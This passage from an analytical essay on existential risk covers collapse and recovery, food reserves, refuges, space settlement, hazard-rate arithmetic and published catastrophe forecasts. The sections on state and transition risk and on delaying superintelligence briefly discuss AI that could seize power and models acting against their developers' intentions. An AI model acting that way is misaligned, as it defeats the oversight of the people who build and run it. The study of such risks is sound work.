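No war has killed most of humanity, so Hanson had to guess how the curve continues. If everyone is equally vulnerable, a war severe enough to kill eight billion people kills everybody, and he puts the chance of extinction at roughly one in a thousand a year. If people differ greatly in where they live, what they have stored and how healthy they are, the same war kills only about half of humanity, and each further step towards extinction requires a much more severe war. The yearly chance that fewer than 100 people survive is then one in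 500,000.

The two answers differ by a factor of 500 because of a single assumption, so neither is much use as a forecast. Hanson calls the analysis very crude, and other researchers dispute whether power laws fit such data. More usefully, he concludes that the value of preparing for near-extinction depends on how much people differ. If they differ little, almost no disaster would leave humanity close to the line between survival and extinction, and money is better spent on prevention.

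Rodriguez approached the question from the survivors' side in a 2020 analysis of whether collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She worked through three cases:

| Killed directly | Survivors at first | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | none to infrastructure or climate | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | very unlikely |
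| 99.99% | 800,000 | the same, perhaps with biological weapons | fairly unlikely |

She expects extinction to become more likely than survival only if the population falls to between 80,000 and 8,000 people. A population of 100 to 1,000 might be enough to avoid dangerous inbreeding, and Hanson points out that groups of about seventy people settled Polynesia and the Americas.

Many more would die after the initial disaster. Rodriguez calculates that the food and other goods left in shops and warehouses would support billions of people for several months to a year. She expects violent competition until the population is small enough for the remaining supplies to last, perhaps for a decade. During that time, people would have to learn to farm, fish or hunt. These skills are hard to learn by trial and error, and European explorers lost in the Arctic and Australia often starved where local people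 lived well. But one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers who already have most of the skills.

Her strongest argument is that the survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose that 8 million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000.

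Rodriguez acknowledges that the weak point is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were a 5 percent chance of something that killed every group, such as a disease that persisted in animals, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 percent however many groups there were. She also spent only a few hours on some of the questions and describes the work as a first step. Her estimate still shows how pessimistic someone would have to be about every group to expect extinction from famine and disorder alone.

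### What people need to rebuild

Recovery is much harder than survival because it also requires productive farms, knowledge, metals and energy. Rodriguez drew on *The Knowledge*, a book by the scientist Lewis Dartnell about restarting civilisation.

Farming comes first because nobody can become a blacksmith or a teacher until others grow enough food for them. Survivors could take seeds from seed vaults, make fertiliser from manure, wood ash and crushed bones, and rotate their crops. With these methods and simple machines, one farm worker could support five other people, about as many as after Britain's agricultural revolution.

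Most written knowledge would survive. Of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries. But books don't teach everything. People forgot how to make Roman concrete and didn't master the material again until 1824, even though they had the Pantheon as an example. A small population also loses skills more easily, because most pupils end up a little worse than their teacher and only a large group regularly produces some who are better.

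Metals might be easier to obtain than they were the first time, because abandoned cities would contain enormous amounts of refined steel and copper that people could melt down without smelting ore. Reusing some finished parts would save even more time. Accurate machines require precise metal screws, which toolmakers first cut after 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement. Survivors could take a precise screw from a workshop and use it to make others.

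### Whether a second industrial revolution needs coal

Energy is the most common reason for doubting that people could industrialise again. Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and miners have since dug up much of the world's most accessible coal. Dartnell (2015), in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, concluded that it would be difficult. Water wheels and windmills can drive machines and generators, but an iron furnace needs very high temperatures, which are hard to reach even with mirrors that concentrate sunlight. The furnace has to burn something, but the excerpt in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* points out that it doesn't have to be a fossil fuel.

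Charcoal is the obvious substitute for coal, and Brazilian ironworks still use it, but producing it takes a lot of land. In 1850, Britain mined about 50 million tonnes of coal. If a hectare of managed woodland yields one tonne of charcoal a year, replacing that coal would take 500,000 square kilometres of woodland, more than twice the area of Great Britain. A world of a few million survivors would have plenty of forest for ironworks and workshops, but a growing industrial country would soon run short.

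However, easily accessible coal has not run out. Rodriguez cites the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. It is a surface mine, so people could reach the coal without advanced machinery. But they would have to live near it or rebuild a railway, and survivors of a nuclear winter would more likely live in the Southern Hemisphere.

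Depleted fossil fuels would therefore slow a second industrialisation but probably not prevent it if the collapse came within the next few decades. Depletion would become a greater obstacle with every decade of mining and after every collapse, because each new industrial society would use up more of what is left. Burning the remaining coal could also do harm by warming the climate. By the time Rodriguez published her draft, more than two years after writing it, she had become more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

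Even with enough fuel, survivors might not develop industry again. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* summarises an argument by the researcher Jebari that many societies invented farming independently but only one industrialised, although China and Bengal had most of what seems necessary. Rodriguez replies that ideas and goods already travelled around the world in the eighteenth century, so the first industrial revolution would have spread before anyone else could start their own. We can't settle this from a single case. But survivors would know that engines and vaccines are possible, which nobody knew the first time.

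### How long recovery takes and how often it can fail

Rodriguez guesses that a farming society with no inherited advantages would take about 10,000 years to industrialise, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did. She multiplies her estimates of how much leftover goods, books, better health and surviving institutions would help, which suggests recovery could be 3 to 90 times as fast. It would then take 100 to 3,700 years based on the first guess, or 1,000 to 33,000 based on the second.

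Most of the acceleration comes from her guess, which she calls very speculative, that surviving laws, values and scientific habits would make recovery 5 to 10 times as fast. Without this factor, recovery in the better case would take roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. She puts the odds of eventual recovery at 97 to 99.99 percent, but this estimate only compares the time needed with the low rate at which natural disasters might wipe out humanity. It leaves out the possibility that recovery stalls for other reasons.

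Civilisation is unlikely to survive many collapses, even if it would probably recover from any one of them. Suppose a collapse comes every 300 years and each has a 10 percent chance of being permanent. On average the tenth collapse would be the last, so the expected time until then is 10 × 300 = 3,000 years. But a few long runs pull this average up. The chance of recovering from all of the first seven collapses is 0.9^7, or 48 percent, so civilisation would more likely than not end within 2,100 years.

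The expected span depends mostly on the chance that a collapse is final. If that chance were 1 percent, the span would be 30,000 years. If it started at 10 percent and rose by ten percentage points with each collapse, as coal and other resources ran out, the span would be about 1,100 years. The 300-year interval also assumes a fast recovery, since most of Rodriguez's estimates are longer. If the next disaster came before people had recovered, it would hit a farming society, which would have less to lose and no nuclear weapons to destroy itself with.

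For the next few decades, such cycles matter much less than the first collapse. If collapses came at random, once every 300 years on average, the chance of a final one within fifty years would be under 2 percent.

### The danger of standing still

Civilisation might also stagnate, neither collapsing nor progressing, which MacAskill treats as a grave threat. According to *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, he expects stagnation because new ideas become harder to find and people have fewer children as countries grow richer. A shrinking population eventually has fewer researchers, while each discovery requires more of them.

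*The Risks of Stagnation*, an article for Works in Progress, describes a "time of perils" in which people can destroy themselves but don't yet care enough about safety. If growth stopped during this period, the danger would continue every year until a nuclear war or an environmental disaster happened. Faster growth might raise the risk at first, but it would end the period sooner because richer people spend more on safety. An annual risk of 0.1 percent adds up to 63 percent over a thousand years, while an annual risk of 0.2 percent adds up to 18 percent over a century.

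This comparison assumes its conclusion, because it supposes that the dangerous period has an end and that growth leads to it. Growth also funds new weapons, and Bostrom's urn of possible inventions may contain worse ones than any drawn so far. Governments could also make a plateau safer without new inventions, for instance by dismantling warheads.

The population argument is also weaker if AI can do research. AI still speeds up research in both British slowdown scenarios, so the number of human researchers would matter less in them. Birth rates can also change within a few generations, while population decline takes many decades to substantially reduce the number of scientists worldwide. Stagnation is a reason for concern about the coming centuries, but not a good reason to accept serious new risks in this one. Those risks matter when MacAskill, as The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*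 interprets him, wants growth to continue "even at great cost".

### Food reserves and refuges

Food reserves would help in far more disasters than any other preparation for collapse, because nearly all disasters of this kind cause hunger. A person can live for a year on roughly 220 kilograms of grain, so eight billion people would need about 1.8 billion tonnes. At $250 a tonne, that would cost around $440 billion, or $55 a person, before storage. The world harvests only about three billion tonnes of cereals a year, so governments would have to build up such a reserve slowly to avoid driving up prices. Even a three-month reserve would give farmers time to switch crops and governments time to restore trade. It might also keep a disaster from becoming a collapse, because people with enough to eat have less reason to fight.

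Refuges protect against a much rarer event that kills nearly everyone outside. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* examines how refuges could keep a small population alive through a range of disasters. Hanson imagines secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies and a way to watch the surface. He suggests filling them with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and their tools, rather than engineers and computers, because a hundred people can't run an industrial economy. These people would take turns living in the refuge so that their skills stayed fresh.

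A refuge would add almost nothing after a famine that left a billion survivors. It would be most valuable against an engineered disease, if the people inside had entered before anyone knew about the outbreak. Remote islands and submarines already offer some of this protection by accident. A permanently staffed refuge would improve on them because its occupants would have enough supplies to stay isolated for years.

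### Vinge's case for settlements in space

Vinge called self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth humanity's best hope for long-term survival. He wanted them as a refuge that no disaster on Earth could reach, and also as a way to compare many histories instead of only one. Doctors could not learn which diets are dangerous from one person's life, but they learned a great deal by following thousands of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, for decades. Similarly, if hundreds of settlements developed separately and exchanged their experience by radio, they could find out which weapons, policies and lifespans a civilisation can survive.

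But Vinge urged people to reject any large programme of human spaceflight that didn't first aim to cut launch costs at least tenfold. In 2007, putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000, about as much as in 1980. At such prices, cargo must also be unusually light and reliable, which makes it enormously expensive in itself. He suggested, among other things, that governments promise to buy a certain tonnage every year from whoever met a target price. NASA did something similar in 2008, when it ordered twelve cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion.

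Prices have fallen since, but not tenfold. In 2026, SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 launch is a little over $70 million. The rocket can carry about 17.5 tonnes if the company recovers the first stage, so the price is roughly $4,000 a kilogram. Vinge's range is about $8,000 to $16,000 in today's money, so the price has fallen by a factor of two to four. His condition would require $800 to $1,600. SpaceX is developing Starship, a much larger rocket with two reusable stages, to bring the price well below that, but the price will depend on how often each rocket can fly and how much repair it needs between flights.

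The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make extinction more likely. The rockets that opened up space also carry nuclear warheads, and anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can push one towards it. Settlements on other worlds would grow apart from Earth and might become enemies with little to lose from its destruction. Vinge had conceded that cheap access to space comes very close to being a weapon of mass destruction, but he thought the risk would be short-lived and worth taking. Deudney's point about asteroids suggests that the risk would last as long as there were rivals in space, and the many separate histories Vinge hoped for would create more rivals.

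In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith focus on the practical problems of settling space. Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in Martian gravity, which is 38 percent of Earth's. Martian soil contains toxic salts, dangerous radiation reaches the surface, and no one has kept a sealed ecosystem running for long without outside help. When eight people spent two years in Biosphere 2, a closed complex in Arizona, the operators had to pump in oxygen. Earth would be easier to live on than Mars even after a nuclear war, because it would still have air, water and soil. The Weinersmiths recommend decades of research before anyone tries to build a large settlement.

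A settlement can protect humanity from a disaster on Earth only if it can survive without supplies from Earth, which means making its own medicines, machines and computer chips. Elon Musk has suggested that this would take about a million people. No one has yet gone to Mars, and ships can leave for it economically only every 26 months. If 500 ships with 100 passengers each left at every opportunity, moving a million people would take 43 years, without counting cargo.

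Self-sufficient settlements are therefore very unlikely to affect whether humanity survives the next few decades. People in a colony that still depended on Earth would die soon after people on Earth did. Money for settlements would protect more people if it were spent on Earth. The $4,000 it costs to lift one kilogram into orbit buys enough grain to feed more than seventy people for a year.

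## How the risks add up over decades

A catastrophe with a 1 percent chance each year is unlikely to happen this year or next, but humanity has only about a 61 percent chance of avoiding it for fifty years. To compare futures that last for decades, we need to know how dangerous each year is and whether the danger is growing or shrinking.

The hazard rate, h, is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of surviving T years is S(T) = exp(−∫h dt), where the integral adds up the hazard from now until year T. If the hazard is constant, S(T) is e^(−hT). The hazards in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

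| Illustrative hazard per year | Chance of surviving 50 years | Chance of surviving 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 95% | 82% |
| 0.2%, constant | 90% | 67% |
| 1%, constant | 61% | 14% |
| 1% at first, falling by 5% a year | 83% | 82% |
| 0.1% at first, rising by 0.02 percentage points a year | 74% | 1.5% |

Long-run survival requires the annual hazard to keep falling. If it stays constant, even at a very low level, the chance of survival eventually shrinks to almost nothing. If it starts at 1 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, its sum over all future time is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the chance of survival never drops below e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent.

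Hazards also have to fall fast enough, because if a hazard shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, its sum grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. But it may take a very long time. A hazard of 0.01/(1 + t/10), with t in years, also starts at 1 percent a year and leaves an 84 percent chance of surviving fifty years. That chance takes about ten thousand years to fall to 50 percent. We can therefore learn little about the next few decades from proofs about the infinite future.

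The hazard here includes only disasters from which people can't recover. Preventing half of all collapses would therefore halve the part of the hazard that comes from them, and so would halving the share that are permanent.

Risks from separate sources add up, but some conditions raise several risks at once. Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), told Andy Fitch in an interview about the book that ruling out war between great powers might remove a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. He gave mass unemployment caused by AI as another example of such a condition, because desperate countries might turn to dangerous ideologies.

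### State risks and transition risks

Slower progress reduces some risks and increases others. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished state risks from step risks, which are now usually called transition risks (EA Forum, *State vs. step risk*). A state risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from passing through a change, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes.

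Large nuclear arsenals are a state risk, while the arrival of AI that could seize power is mainly a transition risk. Without an intelligence explosion, humanity avoids or postpones that transition but lives with the state risks for longer.

AI creates state risks too. The economist Li Gan (2026) models both state and transition risks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. State risk accumulates the longer a company uses a model, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model adds a transition risk, which depends on how much capability the company adds, not how fast. Slowing down therefore adds months of state risk without changing the transition risk, unless people use the time to make the transition safer.

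Breaking the transition into small steps doesn't reduce the risk by itself. Suppose one large jump in capability carries a 10 percent risk. Ten smaller jumps, each with a 1 percent risk, would carry a total risk of about 9.6 percent. But if people learned enough from each jump to cut the risk of the next one by a fifth, the total would be only about 4.4 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why gradual progress helps only if people learn from each step and act on what they learn.

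### What a delay has to achieve

Suppose that state risks amount to 0.2 percent a year and that a successful transition to superintelligence would end them. Postponing the transition by ten years then adds a risk of about 2 percent (1 − e^(−0.02) is 1.98 percent), so the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the later transition risk by about 2 percentage points or more. A transition risk of 10 percent, for example, would have to fall below 8.2 percent. The required cut is slightly less than 2 points because the added state risk matters only in cases where an immediate transition would have gone well.

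The result depends heavily on the illustrative state risk of 0.2 percent a year. If that risk were 1 percent a year, the same delay would have to cut the transition risk from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) credits Binder (2021) with the general rule that people should delay the transition to superintelligence as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe transition exceeds the yearly background risk. Under this rule, if the transition risk started at 10 percent and halved every ten years, they should wait about 18 years at a background risk of 0.2 percent a year, but not at all at 1 percent.

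This reasoning makes two assumptions that favour haste. The first is that superintelligence would end the state risks, but if nuclear war remained just as likely afterwards, a delay would add nothing to that danger. The second is that the state risks stay the same during the delay, although governments could use the time to shrink their arsenals or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Even on these assumptions, a state risk of 0.2 percent a year takes 53 years to add up to 10 percent. Someone who cared only about the next fifty years would do slightly better to avoid a transition with a 10 percent risk.

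The case for delay also depends on how much safety research can achieve, which nobody has measured. Gan starts from an AI Futures Project example in which people have a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during an 18-month takeoff at full speed. He then sets the productivity of safety research to fit the project's other judgements. At that productivity, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. To keep the risk near 1 percent a month, it would have to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, which would take at least 17.2 months of such research.

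In Gan's scenario, doing safety research first and then developing AI at the original pace lowers the total risk to 8 percent, even if the research is somewhat less productive than he assumes. But if it were less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the twelve-month limit on delay. The scenario is useful because it identifies what regulators would need to measure, but the reliability of its percentages depends on the judgements behind them.

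Bostrom accepts far higher risks than these because he counts the years that people alive today can expect to live. He puts these at 40 without superintelligence and 1,400 with the medicine it might develop. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now would increase their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x could be as high as 97 percent. If medicine raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. His calculation includes deaths from old age, which the hazard rate used here leaves out because they don't end humanity.

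### Whether growth makes the world safer

Economists have modeled how growth could end the "time of perils" by making people willing to spend more on safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a world where the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If advanced technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain no matter how fast progress is. If it does become safe, faster progress lowers the overall risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level.

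Trammell and Aschenbrenner then assume that new technology always raises the hazard, but that people can lower it by giving up some consumption. People give up more as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with a theory about pollution.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ (gamma), a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly, in proportion to 1/t, where t is time.

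In their illustrative simulation, γ is 1.5, and the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and rises until about 2050. Their equations imply that it peaks at roughly 0.16 percent a year and eventually falls by only 0.4 percent of its level each year, so most of the danger comes after the peak. Humanity's chance of surviving is about 93 percent over the next fifty years and about 65 percent in the long run.

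Speeding up progress therefore improves the odds of survival only slightly in this simulation. Jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points, and an added transition risk of 1.1 percent would cancel the gain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress could raise or lower transition risks. Their result also holds only if governments choose safety policies well and all technologies speed up together. If dangerous technology sped up and protective technology didn't, faster growth could reduce the chance of survival to zero.

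In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk a society should accept in return for growth. In his simplest example, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year of use, and people can stop using it at any time. How long they should use it depends mostly on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, they should use AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. The acceptable risk is considerably higher if AI also helps people live longer.

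Jones's example assumes that stopping is perfectly safe. In the abstract of a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that this isn't true if the world already contains a dangerous technology. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. Their assumption is the better starting point because our world already has nuclear weapons. But their conclusion supports growth in general, and a country can grow its economy without racing to build the most dangerous AI.

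Other models are less hopeful. In one case in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard rises by a constant amount each time consumption doubles, so steady growth produces a steadily rising hazard like the one in the last row of the table above. Wealth may also fail to make the world safer because, as a commenter in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out, fear of conquest can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology at any level of consumption. Rich countries built most of the world's nuclear weapons, so this is a serious problem for any model in which one sensible planner chooses for everyone.

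The philosopher David Thorstad doubts more generally that the present danger, or "time of perils", is temporary. Riley Harris outlines Thorstad's argument in *Summary: High risk, low reward* (2023). If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing all the risk for the current century would raise this to five. If the risk were 50 percent per century, doing so would raise the average from one century to two. The gain is one century in both cases, so high risk alone doesn't make prevention astronomically valuable. Prevention could be that valuable only if the time of perils ended and the risk became very low and stayed low.

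Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting the time of perils to end, which appeal to wealth, settlements in space or growing wisdom. He objected that an early version of the growth model treated consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks come from new knowledge and technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model answers this criticism because in it technology itself raises the hazard. They agree with Thorstad that people have mostly asserted the time-of-perils view without defending it.

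His objection weakens the case for accepting a large transition risk now in the hope of permanent safety afterwards. Preventing a catastrophe in the next fifty years is still just as worthwhile, because it would save billions of lives.

### Published estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six (AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, 2020). This was his own judgement after reviewing the evidence. He attributed most of the risk to AI, which he put at one in ten, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand for nuclear war.

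The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together superforecasters and experts on the various risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them, with incentives to persuade one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its expert panel about slow and rapid AI progress separately, in a survey of May and June 2026. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years.

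The last column of this table converts each estimate into the constant yearly hazard that would produce it.

| Estimate | Event | Probability | Equivalent hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | existential catastrophe within 100 years | 17% | 0.18% |
| Tournament, experts | extinction by 2100 | 6% | 0.08% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Tournament, experts | over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 20% | 0.29% |
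| Tournament, superforecasters | over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 9% | 0.12% |
| 2026 panel, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 2026 panel, rapid AI progress | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |

The panel's median forecast for 2050 was a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe if progress is slow and a 5 percent chance if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it gives society less time to adapt.

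In the slow case, the experts attributed about 30 percent of all catastrophic risk to AI. Since the table puts the risk from AI at 2 percent, the total risk by 2100 would be very roughly 7 percent. In the rapid case, they put the total at 15 percent. Other causes therefore contribute around 5 percentage points in either case. Combining medians like this is crude, but it suggests that these experts expect slow AI progress to remove much of the risk from AI and little of the risk from other causes.

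### Why the numbers are weak

Ord told Fitch that pinning down a 1 percent chance by experiment might take a thousand trials. We couldn't learn from even one trial of human extinction, so forecasters have to reason from indirect evidence. Our survival so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If a catastrophe had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, we had about a 45 percent chance of avoiding it in the 81 years since 1945, compared with 92 percent if the annual chance was 0.1 percent. Someone who had considered the two rates equally probable should therefore now favour the lower one by only about two to one.

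Discussion doesn't settle the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another study, which brought together sceptics and people worried about AI. Neither side moved much towards the other. They were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and answering one of the most important near-term questions they identified would close the gap by only about 1 point. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were closer, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the worried group, so part of the dispute is about when harm would come.

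Estimates also vary with the event being forecast. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts put the chance at one in five that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. They rated the risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Their figure is at least twenty times the 2026 panel's for 2030, but the panel considered a disaster that would kill more than 800 million people.

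Nearly all these forecasts measure deaths, so they miss a future in which everyone survives but nobody can change the government. The 2026 panel comes closest with a question about democracies becoming authoritarian, which would be a grave loss but not necessarily a permanent one. If AI progress is rapid, its median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that this happens by 2040 to two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies.

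A forecast for a world with slow AI progress isn't a forecast of what would happen if governments slowed AI down. Progress might be slow because of a war over chip factories, for example, and the war itself would make the world more dangerous. The estimates are good evidence of how much informed people disagree, but they can't support fine distinctions between policies.

### Comparing the four families of futures

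Since no published estimate covers each family separately, the comparison has to be qualitative.

| Family | Main state risks | Main transition risk | What would lower the hazard | Can people correct errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | nuclear war, engineered disease, spread of existing models | a sudden breakthrough after years of calm | smaller arsenals, disease detection, better software, continued safety research | usually, but with little time after a breakthrough |
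| Capable AI spreads slowly | the same, with attackers adopting AI before defenders | rapid AI research inside a laboratory | faster adoption of defences, incident reporting, limits on what AI may do | mostly, but nobody can recall an openly released model |
| AI gradually replaces people | concentrated power, dependence on a few suppliers, lost skills | the point after which people can't take decisions back | early guarantees of income and rights, substitute suppliers, human control of force | at first, but less each year |
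| Governments hold AI back | war between rivals, secret projects, abuse by the enforcers | collapse of the agreement, or a planned handover to AI | inspections, safety research, agreed rules for raising limits | while the agreement holds, but not after a handover |

How a stall ends may matter as much as all the years before. Suppose state risks are 0.2 percent a year for fifty years, with an even chance of a breakthrough that carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. The state risks alone would leave a 90 percent chance of survival, and the possible breakthrough lowers it to 81 percent. Slow diffusion does better if it replaces one large transition with many small ones that people learn from, but a secret laboratory advance would remove that advantage.

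When governments agree to hold AI back, the risk that the agreement collapses can be a larger danger than the state risks it prolongs. An agreement with a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 26 percent chance of collapsing within ten years. If the resumed race carried a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, a possible collapse would add about 13 percentage points of risk over the decade, compared with 2 points from state risks of 0.2 percent a year. These figures are illustrative too, and without any agreement the race might already be under way. But they suggest that negotiators should care at least as much about how long a deal will last as about how strict it is.

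A constant hazard fits the gradual replacement of people worst, because each year of dependence makes the next loss of control harder to reverse. The rising hazard in the first table fits better. Over fifty years, the last decade contributes five times as much risk as the first, but the first decade is when people have the most power to reduce the risk, because employers and governments still need them.
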